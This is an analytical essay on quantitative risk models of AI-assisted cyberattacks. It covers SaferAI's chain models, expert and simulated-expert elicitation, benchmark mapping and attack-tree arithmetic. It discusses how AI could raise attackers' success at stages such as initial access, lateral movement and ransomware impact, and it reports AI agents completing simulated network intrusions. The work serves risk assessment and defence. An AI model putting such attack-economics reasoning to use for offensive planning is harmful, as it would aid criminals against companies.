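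Good work at an early stage can improve the odds at later ones. Where Murray and colleagues set the chance of success at reconnaissance and preparation to 100%, it can't go any higher, but they point out that the quality of the work can still vary greatly. In their model of a criminal who breaks into companies and sells the access, good reconnaissance helps the criminal choose an industry that is easy to exploit and write a more convincing story for the deceptive email. Good preparation produces malicious software that antivirus programs are less likely to catch.

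They therefore want such improvements to appear as higher probabilities at the later stages. Small increases at many stages can raise the overall chance of success considerably. The 6.4% chance of success in the small-company ransomware model comes from nine stages with probabilities between 50% and 90%. If better reconnaissance made each stage 5% more likely to succeed (60% would become 63%, for example), overall success would rise to 9.9%, a gain of more than half. An expert asked about each stage separately could easily overlook the combined effect.

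Reconnaissance can also help attackers choose whom to attack. In the earlier example of 100 careless and 100 careful companies, attackers reached the valuable server in 72 careless companies and 2 careful ones, or 37% of the total. If they could tell the two kinds apart from outside and attacked only careless companies, they would succeed 72% of the time without getting better at intrusion. Even if only 80% of the companies they chose were careless, they would succeed 58% of the time.

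This advantage depends on attackers having more targets than they have time to attack. If a group will attack all 200 companies anyway, knowing which are careless only lets it attack those first. If many groups have the same information, they will compete for the same weak companies, which may tighten their security after the first attack. Weak targets may also have less to steal. Ransomware gangs tend to set their demands according to what the victim can afford, so a group that moves to smaller and more careless companies may succeed more often but earn less each time. Attackers also already research their victims' finances and look for known flaws, so AI helps only to the extent that it chooses targets better than they do.

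Help at an early stage can also make later stages harder. Murray and colleagues mention attackers who get in but leak identifying information, which may hurt their chances later even though the first stage counts as a success. An AI tool that broke in quickly but noisily could have this effect. In the four-stage chain, if AI raised the first stage's success rate from 95% to 100% but lowered the last stage's from 2% to 1.8%, the attacker would be worse off overall.

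### New attackers

The novice in the earlier example succeeds about once in 1,850 attempts, or once in 65 with AI that brings the first three stages up to an expert's level. Suppose a success earns $100,000 and an attempt costs $500 in time and tools. The average attempt then earns $54 without AI and about $1,540 with it, before costs. Someone weighing up the costs would therefore attempt intrusions only with AI.

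The effect on the total can be large. If 50 expert groups make 20 attempts each per year, about 15 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If 500 novices then join in with four attempts each, they add 2,000 attempts and about 31 successes, so the total triples to 46. The volume uplift is 3, but the efficacy uplift for the experts is 1, since AI has not helped them or made the hardest stage easier. A study that measured only how much AI helps experienced attackers would miss the whole increase.

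The strongest objection is that technical skill may not be what keeps people out. Experts in the workshop said the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate is getting accepted as one. The ransomware operator LockBit, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some thought newcomers could use old, publicly available ransomware code without an operator, particularly in places with weak law enforcement. Others replied that victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a name they recognise. The simulated experts were divided over the same question, and some put more weight on money, criminal contacts and willingness to take risks than on technical knowledge.

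New attackers could also come from existing criminal groups. Murray and colleagues assume that there are about 200 affiliate groups with roughly ten members each, but that only about ten of these groups carry out the kind of attack in the model. The others choose victims of a different size, use a different way in or don't combine theft with encryption. One suggestion at the workshop was that AI could lead more of the 200 to take up this kind of attack. These groups already have the contacts and the money, so the non-technical barriers would matter less to them. But a group that switches from another kind of crime adds less harm than a new group would, because its old attacks stop, and a model that covers only one kind of attack leaves out that reduction.

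New attackers also make no difference if they have no chance of passing the hard stage. Even if they have some chance, they may contribute less than one would expect from their numbers. The experts thought that AI could help weaker groups more than stronger ones, but also that weaker groups might carry out fewer attacks and so add less to the total.

### Trying again

So far the attacker has had one try at each stage, but an attacker who is already inside a network can often try something else after a failure. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success within n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 10% chance per try, the chance of success within ten tries is about 65%.

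Tries are rarely free, because a failure may alert the defenders. Suppose that each failure carries a 10% chance of eviction, meaning that the defenders find the attacker and shut them out. Ten tries now give a 46% chance of success. More tries hardly help after that, since an attacker who keeps going will eventually either succeed or get caught. If e is the chance of eviction after a failure, the most that unlimited tries can achieve is

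p / (p + (1 − p)e)

which is 53% here.

| Chance of eviction after each failure | One try | Five tries | Ten tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% | 65% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 46% | 53% |
| 30% | 10% | 24% | 27% | 27% |

An attacker who loses a foothold has to repeat the easy stages to get another chance at the hard one. If AI makes it easier to get back in, eviction sets the attacker back less. An attacker with a 46% chance of success per foothold has a 71% chance with two footholds, provided that the defenders learn nothing from the first intrusion. That assumption favors the attacker, since defenders who have just evicted someone will probably be watching for a return.

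Retries also determine whether persistence can replace skill. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, the economist Garett Jones contrasts the work Kremer describes with "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. A hard stage that allows retries without penalty is close to foolproof. A mediocre attacker with a 5% chance per try needs about 21 tries to match what a better one, with a 10% chance, achieves in ten, and AI can supply the extra tries cheaply. Good detection makes skill valuable again. With a 10% chance of eviction after each failure, the mediocre attacker's overall chance of success can never exceed 34%, however many tries the AI makes, while the better attacker's can reach 53%.

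All these figures assume that a failed try doesn't change the next one's chance of success. But if the attacker fails because the valuable server has no connection to the rest of the network, every later try will fail too. The simulated experts gave this kind of reason for expecting little from AI at lateral movement. The human experts saw more potential in AI's ability to carry out long sequences of trial and error, though they also warned that this could alert defenders.

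### Other ways to the same goal

A chain describes one way of carrying out an attack, and an attacker who is stuck may have others. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed setting them all out in a diagram. The attacker's goal goes at the top and branches into the ways of achieving it, which branch again into smaller steps. Each branching point is an OR node or an AND node, which work like the OR-gates and AND-gates described earlier. In his example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting it open, learning the combination or arranging in advance for it to be installed badly, so the top of the tree is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it. This is an AND node, because the thief must both get the owner to say it and be listening at the time.

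Once the tree is complete, an analyst can put values on the smallest steps and work upwards. At an AND node, probabilities multiply as they do in a chain. At an OR node whose branches are independent, the chance of success is 1 minus the chance that every branch fails. Suppose that an attacker can enter a network by one route with a 10% chance of success and by another with a 2% chance. Trying both gives

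1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118

or about 12%. Most attackers would hardly bother with the second route. But if AI raises it to 40%, the chance of getting in becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%. Somebody who looked only at the route that attackers were using would have seen no change.

The size of the gain depends on whether the attacker can try both routes. Murray and colleagues use a separate rule, CHOICE, for cases where any one technique is enough but the attacker can attempt only one. The attacker then uses the better route. If one route has a 10% chance of success and the other 2%, improving the weaker route to 9% leaves the chance of entry at 10%, while improving it to 40% raises the chance of entry to 40%. If the attacker can try both, the improvement to 9% also helps, raising the combined chance from 12% to 18%.

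Costs combine differently from probabilities. In Schneier's trees, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. So each dollar saved on a required step takes a dollar off the cost of the whole attack, however easy the step was. Suppose an attack requires three steps that cost $10,000, $20,000 and $80,000, and the data is worth $100,000. The total cost is $110,000, so the attack isn't worth carrying out. If AI cuts the cost of the second step to $5,000, the total falls to $95,000 and the attack becomes profitable, even though the most expensive step still costs $80,000.

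Schneier uses the cheapest-branch rule to show why strengthening one defense can help less than expected. In his example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, raising the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats. Schneier also argues that longer encryption keys hardly improve the security of PGP, an email encryption program, because spying on the recipient's computer is much easier than breaking the encryption. The attacker can therefore skip the stage that most people would have called the hardest.

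An alternative route helps the attacker most when it bypasses the hard stage. The workshop experts said that attackers may be able to move laterally either by exploiting software flaws or by deceiving employees, and that an AI without strong technical skills could help with the deception. If the only known way past a stage works 2% of the time, adding an independent one that works 10% of the time raises the chance of getting past it to about 12%, nearly six times as high. Alternative ways into the network help less if the attacker still faces the same 2% stage afterwards. If every other stage is certain to succeed, raising the chance of entry from 12% to 46% almost quadruples the chance of overall success, but only from 0.24% to 0.92%.

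The routes also have to fail for different reasons. A company that trains its staff well may also fix its software promptly, and then an attacker who fails by one route will probably fail by the other. Which routes are open also depends on the attacker. Schneier writes that an attacker's skill, access, money and aversion to risk determine which parts of an attack tree defenders need to worry about. For example, bored students are unlikely to resort to bribery or blackmail, but organised criminals may.

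Despite these advantages, Murray and colleagues decided against using full attack trees. A tree for one specific network wouldn't represent the variety of real ones, there is little data at that level of detail, and experts would have to estimate very many probabilities. Their models allow for alternative techniques within a stage, but not for alternative paths through the whole attack. This is a reasonable compromise, but the models can't represent cases where AI help makes a previously unused path the main one.

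### Gains that wait for the hard stage

Help at the easy stages makes a later advance at the hard one more valuable, so its full effect may come long after the help itself. Suppose an attack has five easy stages, each with an 80% chance of success, and one hard stage with a 1% chance. About 3 attempts in 1,000 succeed. AI that raises the chance at each easy stage to 98% increases this to about 9, or six more successful attacks. If the chance at the hard stage later rises to 50% for any reason, 164 attempts in 1,000 would succeed without the earlier help and 452 with it. The same help then adds 288 successes instead of six.

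Its proportional value has not changed, because it still multiplies the number of successes by about 2.8. A capacity limit has a more abrupt effect. Doubling the supply of footholds from 100 to 200 a week achieved nothing for the team that could exploit only five a week. If the team later becomes able to exploit and sell 1,000 a week, the same increase doubles its output.

Tests of AI agents show a pattern that resembles a stored effect. Anterola and colleagues compare results from a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 steps, and Opus 4.6, released the following February, completed 16. Opus 4.5 never finished the whole attack in 15 attempts, and neither did Opus 4.6 in 10. Two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both averaged 22 steps,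 but GPT-5.5 finished two attempts out of ten and Mythos Preview finished six. Counting only complete attacks would have shown no progress between the first two models. The results don't isolate a stored effect, though, because the later models may have been better at the early steps as well as the late ones. The completion rates are also imprecise, with ten attempts each. Anterola and colleagues put the range for two out of ten at roughly 3% to 56%.

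The simulated experts expected something similar in the model of attacks on large infrastructure. Murray and colleagues report that the experts' explanations often mentioned "narrow bottlenecks, which, once surpassed," would allow much greater offensive capabilities. The experts thought that the AI of late 2025 couldn't meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives an economic reason to be careful about extrapolating trends. In its model, the returns to better AI can fall before they rise, so even if recent improvements seem to achieve little, later ones may achieve more.

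Stored gains can also disappear. Companies fix the flaws that gave attackers their footholds, security firms learn to recognise the attackers' tools, and better scam emails work less well if people stop trusting email. If the hard stage stays hard for five years, much of what AI added at the easy stages in the first year may be gone by then.

The AI that finally solves the hard stage may be good at the easy ones anyway. In that case, earlier help would affect only how quickly attackers reach the same capability. Groups that already use AI for the easy stages could take advantage of the new model within days, while others would still have to build their tools. Earlier help has a more lasting effect if something other than AI gets attackers past the hard stage, such as a leak of a government's hacking tools or the discovery of a flaw in software that thousands of companies use. Attackers would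 still depend on the earlier gains for the rest of the chain.

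## How do risk models build a chain from expert estimates, and what do they find?

How much any of these responses adds to real harm depends on the numbers in the chain, and for most kinds of attack nobody has measured them. Other industries with this problem use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates and uncertainty ranges from specialists. The American nuclear regulator, for example, uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, attempt to do the same for cyberattacks that use AI in nine detailed models.

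### Choosing the attacks and their stages

Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers come from a scale of "operational capacity" (OC) that runs from amateurs to the most capable states and was developed at the research organisation RAND.

| Level | Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur with up to $1,000 | Deceptive emails followed by altered invoices |
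| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords; breaking in to sell the access |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | A leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company; sabotage of a larger one |
| OC5 | The top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

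The team narrowed the set to nine by favouring attacks that have often happened and removing near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. They also kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so a finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine is weaker evidence about cybercrime in general than it seems.

For each attack, they then went through the 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time and kept those where a failure would end the attack. The model of ransomware against small companies keeps 11. It omits Persistence because gangs increasingly finish within a day and may not need a lasting foothold. It omits Defense Evasion because nearly every other stage already requires the attacker to avoid detection, so a separate probability would count the same failures twice. It also omits Credential Access, which overlaps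 in a similar way with Privilege Escalation.

Leaving out a stage amounts to assuming it always succeeds, so each omission raises the estimated chance of overall success unless the remaining probabilities allow for that kind of failure. The model also defines success narrowly, counting a gang that steals the data but can't encrypt it as having failed, even though it could still demand money to keep the data private. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both stealing and encrypting data, now increasingly only steals it.

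### The baseline for small-company ransomware

For each stage of the baseline, the team chose a most likely value and a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Stage | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | – |
| Resource Development | 100% | – |
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
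| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact (encrypting the data) | 80% | 60–90% |

The most likely values multiply to 6.4%, the chance of technical success used in the earlier examples. The model also has a last stage, in which the victim decides whether to pay. About 30% do, so only about 2% of attempts bring in a ransom. The team counts this stage in the harm rather than in the 6.4%, because a victim who refuses to pay still has to recover from the attack.

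With ten gangs, 200 attempts per gang each year and harm of about $0.8 million per success, the expected harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Multiplying the low ends of all the stage ranges gives a 0.1% chance of success, and multiplying the high ends gives 43%. If the other factors are also set to their low or high ends, the yearly harm ranges from about $29,000 to $16 billion. The factors are very unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, but the wide spread shows that the $102 million estimate is very uncertain.

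### Where the baseline numbers come from

There is little public data about most of these quantities. Attackers rarely publish anything about their failures, and victims often keep attacks quiet.

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of gangs from a total of about 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide, which they extrapolate from LockBit's size at its height. They assume that roughly 200 of these are the ten-person groups mentioned earlier, that 40% of the groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those combine theft with encryption, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine, which they round to ten. The second 40% is especially doubtful. Estimates of the share of attacks involving data theft range from 30% to 96% in the sources they consulted, partly because definitions of data theft differ. Replacing the second 40% with 90% would give about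 21 gangs.

The team has three estimates of the number of attempts per year. The estimate described earlier, of three attempts a week, gives about 150. Working backwards from known successes gives 350, and working backwards from how often a gang might need a payment to stay motivated gives 400. The team settles on 200, giving the most weight to the first estimate. Both of the higher figures assume a success rate of about 10%, not the model's 6.4%. The 350 also assumes three or four successes per person per year, but some of the underlying data counts successes per affiliate, and an affiliate in this model is a whole gang. If a gang has three or four successes a year, the same calculation gives about 35 attempts.

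The stage probabilities rest mostly on statistics about defences. The team found that 34% of medium-sized companies use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and that 58% of backups fail during recovery. These figures suggest that attackers often succeed, but they don't show how often. The team therefore needed judgement to reach estimates such as 70% for Privilege Escalation and 80% for Impact, and one outside expert reviewed each baseline model. The costs are also unstable. In the team's main survey, the average cost of recovering from ransomware, across companies of all sizes, fell from $2.83 million to $1.53 million in a year.

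The team checked the result against total ransom payments. In the model, each gang takes about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If everyone the team thinks works as an affiliate earned as much per person as these gangs do, total payments would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The comparison supports the model's order of magnitude for ransoms, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled harm. The check also doesn't show whether the individual factors are right, because a gang that made 400 attempts with a 3.2% success rate would earn the same amount.

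### Tying the stages to benchmarks

To estimate the effect of AI, the team chose two benchmarks of AI capability from the two dozen they looked at. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, such as breaking a weak cipher or exploiting a flawed web page. Each task's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and tests whether an AI agent can find, exploit or fix them. The risk models use only the finding tasks, which are the hardest.

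Each factor in a model depends on one benchmark. In the small-company ransomware model, BountyBench informs the estimates for Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, the number of gangs and the number of attempts. Cybench informs the estimates for Lateral Movement, Impact, ransom payment and the cost of recovery. For each factor, experts assume that an AI can solve a specific task and all easier ones, then estimate what the factor would be if attackers had that AI. Anyone can then use a new AI's benchmark results to look up its estimated risk without going back to the experts.

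The benchmarks fit some stages poorly. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither suits Lateral Movement, and they chose Cybench because a few of its tasks involve several servers. They also use Cybench for the decision to pay a ransom, reasoning that skill in cryptography gives some indication of the quality of the encryption. The human experts found it hard to draw conclusions about negotiation from such tasks. Some pointed out that programming and persuasion skills tended to improve together in older AI models, but that newer training methods can produce a model that is much better at technical work and hardly any better at writing.

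The team also has to convert a benchmark score into a "hardest task solved", but AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best agent the team knew of had found five flaws, which the team ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treats the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and none of the harder ones. The agent had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

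### Asking the experts

The team collected estimates with the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The experts first work alone. For each question, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. Then they meet to discuss their answers and reasons, and each gives a final estimate in private. The discussion is supposed to bring out evidence and clear up misunderstandings about the question, without requiring anyone to agree. Any remaining differences go into the final calculation.

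Collecting these estimates takes a lot of work. The small-company ransomware model has ten factors for the experts to estimate, each with five benchmark tasks, so every expert had to answer 50 questions, giving ranges and reasons, and then revise the answers. The team did not ask about stages with a baseline of at least 85%. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They completed only this one model.

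The experts' answers were not always consistent. One expert's figure for a factor was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't taken the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. The team also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as someone who knew their view was unusual might. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. This suggests that a wide range may not mean the same thing from every expert, though it doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

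For the other eight models, the team simulated experts by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different roles, including a network defence specialist, an engineer who analyses malicious software and an analyst of attackers' behaviour. Each simulated expert broke the benchmark task into steps, judged how hard the steps were and then estimated the factor. The team used one round because a second round didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values. The five roles give some variety, but they all rely on the same model's knowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

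### From estimates to a distribution

The next step is to turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. For probabilities, the team uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve that always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest possible value a, a most likely value m and a highest possible value b. Its mean is

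(a + 4m + b) / 6

If there are between 1 and 40 gangs, and 10 is the most likely number, the mean is 13.5. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the range extends much further above 10 than below it.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. It repeats this 100,000 times for the results below. Each repetition uses only one expert's estimates, so if an expert expects AI to help attackers a lot at every stage, those high estimates aren't mixed with someone else's low ones.

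The simulated experts' most likely values for small-company ransomware were roughly these:

| Factor | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
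| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |

A "saturated" AI can reliably solve the tasks in both benchmarks. Simple multiplication, with the other stages kept at their baseline values, gives a chance of success of about 10% with the AI of October 2025 and 13% with a saturated AI, up from 6.4%. The expected harm rises from about $100 million a year to $250 million with the October 2025 AI and $550 million with the saturated one. No single factor much more than doubles, but together they increase the harm more than fivefold.

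The simulation's own most likely totals are lower, at $103 million and $196 million, because when many uncertain numbers are multiplied, one or two low ones are enough to make the product small. Most results therefore cluster at the low end, with a long tail of high ones. The 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion for the AI of October 2025, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion at saturation. The most likely chance of success in the simulation is 1.6% with the AI of October 2025. This can't be compared directly with the baseline's 6.4%, because the 6.4% is a product of most likely values and the 1.6% is the peak of a lopsided distribution. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that AI makes attackers less successful. Murray and colleagues instead compare the mean of one simulation with the mean of another.

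### What the nine models show

With the AI of October 2025, expected harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine models. The amateur's email fraud had the biggest proportional increase, because the simulated experts thought that existing AI could write personalised messages and gather information about victims. Saturating the benchmarks generally increased the estimated harm further. An attacker's skill had no clear relationship to the benefit from AI, and no single factor dominated.

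The team also compared attacks on small and large targets to see whether AI would help attackers move to larger, better defended victims. The ransomware models showed no clear shift. As AI improved, more gangs attacked small companies, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For electricity companies, the number of attackers grew more for large targets than for small ones, especially at saturation, but the number of successful attacks grew less for large targets.

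In the models of ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, expected harm was lower with the AI of October 2025 than in the baseline. This was partly because the simulated experts expected the tools of the time to hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. It was also partly because the experts' estimated ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

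The PERT formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the baseline estimate is 1 to 40 gangs, with 10 most likely, so the mean is 13.5. A simulated expert that judges AI to make no difference might again answer 10, but with a range of 5 to 15. The mean would then fall by about a quarter, to 10, even though the most likely number is unchanged. If the same thing happened to three factors, their product would fall by almost 60%. The apparent reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI of that period made these attackers less dangerous. The problem could also hide increases elsewhere, and the team found several models in which individual factors fell in this way while the total rose.

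### Why people and simulated experts disagreed

The small-company ransomware model is the only one with estimates from both people and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were as much as 70% lower. The total increase in risk was much higher when calculated from the human estimates, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

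Multiplying estimates can turn moderate disagreements into one this large. If one group's estimates for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the harm per success are each 70% lower than the other's, its total is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the other group's total. If each estimate is half as high, the total is one eighth as large.

The agreement on probabilities is also less impressive than it looks, because the probabilities have limited room to rise. The five technical stages that the experts estimated have baseline success rates of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, so raising them all to 100% would multiply the attackers' overall success rate by 9.2. Any plausible estimate of AI's combined effect at these stages must therefore fall between 1 and 9.2. The model sets no such limit on the number of gangs, which an expert could estimate will grow a hundredfold.

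The human experts' answers fit this explanation. They disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that the upper limit on probabilities could explain both patterns. An expert who believes that very capable AI would transform ransomware can raise the probabilities for the attack's stages only so far, so most of that belief goes into the estimates of how many gangs there are, how many attempts they make and how much damage they do. Technical benchmarks also provide the least evidence about these quantities.

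The results from the human experts depend heavily on the highest estimates. More than three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean, which could change a lot if one or two of the nine experts dropped out. The high estimates may still be right, and a small chance of enormous damage may be the most important part of the problem.

The human experts also assumed a weaker AI than the simulated experts did for the factors tied to Cybench, yet they still expected more harm. For the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' Cybench setting was a task that had taken the fastest human team 43 minutes. The human experts had seen fewer tasks, so the closest match in their set had taken 11 minutes.

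The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though their instructions said that the AI could also solve all the easier ones. The drop in Execution from 61% to 60% in the table may be a small example. The human experts were more consistent, perhaps because they saw all the tasks at once and knew that their estimates should rise with difficulty.

### What does a benchmark score say about an attack?

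An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered just one stage, which made the experts' reasons for disagreeing easier to see. In its scenario, a criminal group has used a deceptive email to get into a large American company and now has to develop and install malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts then considered five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI could solve.

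The experts thought that the AI of the time would raise the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that an AI able to saturate Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Only seven of the 20 experts invited answered all the questions, and the study excluded two of those seven because they had misunderstood the questions.

The experts worked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. The other group thought that competition tasks are too neat, because real malicious software has to deal with many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of an AI. For the fourth task, which had taken people about four hours, the three remaining experts in the first group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while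 the two remaining experts in the second group both said 33%.

Discussion may have widened this gap. One member of the first group started at 40% for that task and moved to 55% after hearing the others, while the members of the second group started at 35% and 32%. With so few people and only 15 minutes for each task, the estimates could depend heavily on who happened to speak to whom. Some participants also felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate each time.

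If nothing else in the chain changed, an increase from 25% to 33% at this stage would raise the number of successful attacks by about a third, while an increase to 60% would more than double it. Better measurement of what AI can do on Cybench wouldn't show which estimate is right, because both groups already assumed that the AI could solve the task. Murray and colleagues conclude that more competition-style tasks won't help much, and recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as studies that compare people's success with and without AI.

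The later models use longer deliberation and add BountyBench, whose flaws come from real software. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. This may be because the experts found BountyBench more relevant to real attacks, or because the five BountyBench tasks covered a wider range of difficulty.

### If AI has already saturated the benchmarks

The benchmark results in the models are now more than a year old. In those results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and an OpenAI agent found 12.5% of the BountyBench flaws. The second figure was probably too low even then, because nobody had updated the public BountyBench results for newer models. The claim in Axios that Armadin's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark by July 2026 would cover both benchmarks if taken literally. An ordinary criminal with an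 ordinary AI model might do less well, but the scenario in the saturated column does not look distant.

If AI has reached that level, the last column gives the risk models' estimate for the present. For small-company ransomware, the most likely total from the simulated experts is about $196 million a year instead of $103 million, and the human experts' estimates imply a larger increase over the baseline. But the risk models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve. If safeguards keep some criminals from using the best AI models, or companies use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws, the harm could be lower than estimated even if the benchmark scores are right.

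Saturation would also prevent the models from measuring further progress, because an AI that barely manages the hardest tasks gets the same estimate as one that does them easily. The team therefore required benchmarks that AI had not yet saturated. Once AI saturated those, they would need harder benchmarks and new expert estimates. SaferAI's researchers think relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the approach, and they are working on adding other evidence, such as results from cyber ranges and records of real incidents.

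A forecast about hypothetical AI would also become a checkable claim about the present. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when the real yearly figures show no change, in which case someone should review the model. This check would be difficult for the nine attacks, because nobody publishes yearly losses from, say, groups of ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees through software flaws. A large overall increase in ransomware losses would be consistent with the model but could have many other causes.

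### Would it be better to ask about the total?

Instead of building a chain, one could describe a new AI model to experts in as much detail as possible and ask them how much damage it will do in a year. Experts could then use everything they know about the AI, not just its results on two benchmarks. They could also allow for reactions that the chain leaves out. For example, many more criminals may take up an attack if it becomes very profitable, and companies may spend more on security if losses grow.

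Another reason to ask experts directly about the total is that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages combine or about something the chain omits. Using only their answers about the stages would hide this disagreement, because the modellers chose the chain's structure.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. When a question is broad, each expert may imagine a different attack, and it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. The researchers also cite older studies in which breaking a judgement into parts improved it. And a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know when deciding how to spend money. The researchers accept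 that multiplying the parts may lose the benefit of better answers about each one, and would like to try both methods and use one to check the other.

Multiplying estimates can seriously compound their errors. If an expert's estimates for nine stages are each 10% too low, the product is only 39% of what it should be. A direct estimate avoids this, but when it is wrong, nobody can see which part of the reasoning failed. The questions about individual stages can also be hard to answer, because an expert has to give one number for a tactic that the attacker may use many times.

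The modellers could test this with a small extension of the existing procedure. They could first ask each expert to estimate the yearly total directly, then show the expert the total implied by their other answers and ask which figure they believe.

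## How much do assumptions about independence change the answer?

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of a chain doesn't assume that the stages are independent, as long as each probability is conditional on success at every earlier stage. The result can be wrong if an expert estimating a stage pictures attackers in general instead of those who got that far, or accounts for only some of the earlier successes.

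A chain model needs the probability of success at each stage given success at the earlier ones, but it is easy to use an unconditional probability by mistake. Murray and colleagues based many of their baseline stage probabilities on statistics about defences, such as the 34% of medium-sized companies that use multi-factor authentication. The share is probably lower among companies that attackers have already entered, because the extra login step would have kept some attackers out. Anterola and colleagues correctly define each phase probability as conditional on success in all prior phases, but for one class of criminal group they take the values from Murray and colleagues' small-company ransomware model. They also say that they neglect correlation between stages, although probabilities that met their definition would already include it.

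A reviewer may also miss the problem. In a test described in their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is some reassurance that reviewers catch gross errors, but an unconditional probability can look reasonable because it is the right answer to a slightly different question.

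### Is it enough to condition on the previous stage?

Murray and colleagues write out the full chain rule, in which each tactic's probability depends on success at all the earlier ones. They then argue that, since the attack fails if any tactic fails, it is "equivalent" to condition each tactic only on the one before. So they ask experts for

P(success at stage i | success at stage i − 1, benchmark score)

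This simplifies the question, but the two versions are equivalent only if success at each stage requires success at all earlier ones. For example, someone who has moved between machines inside a network must already have got into it, so an expert who assumes successful lateral movement also assumes successful initial access.

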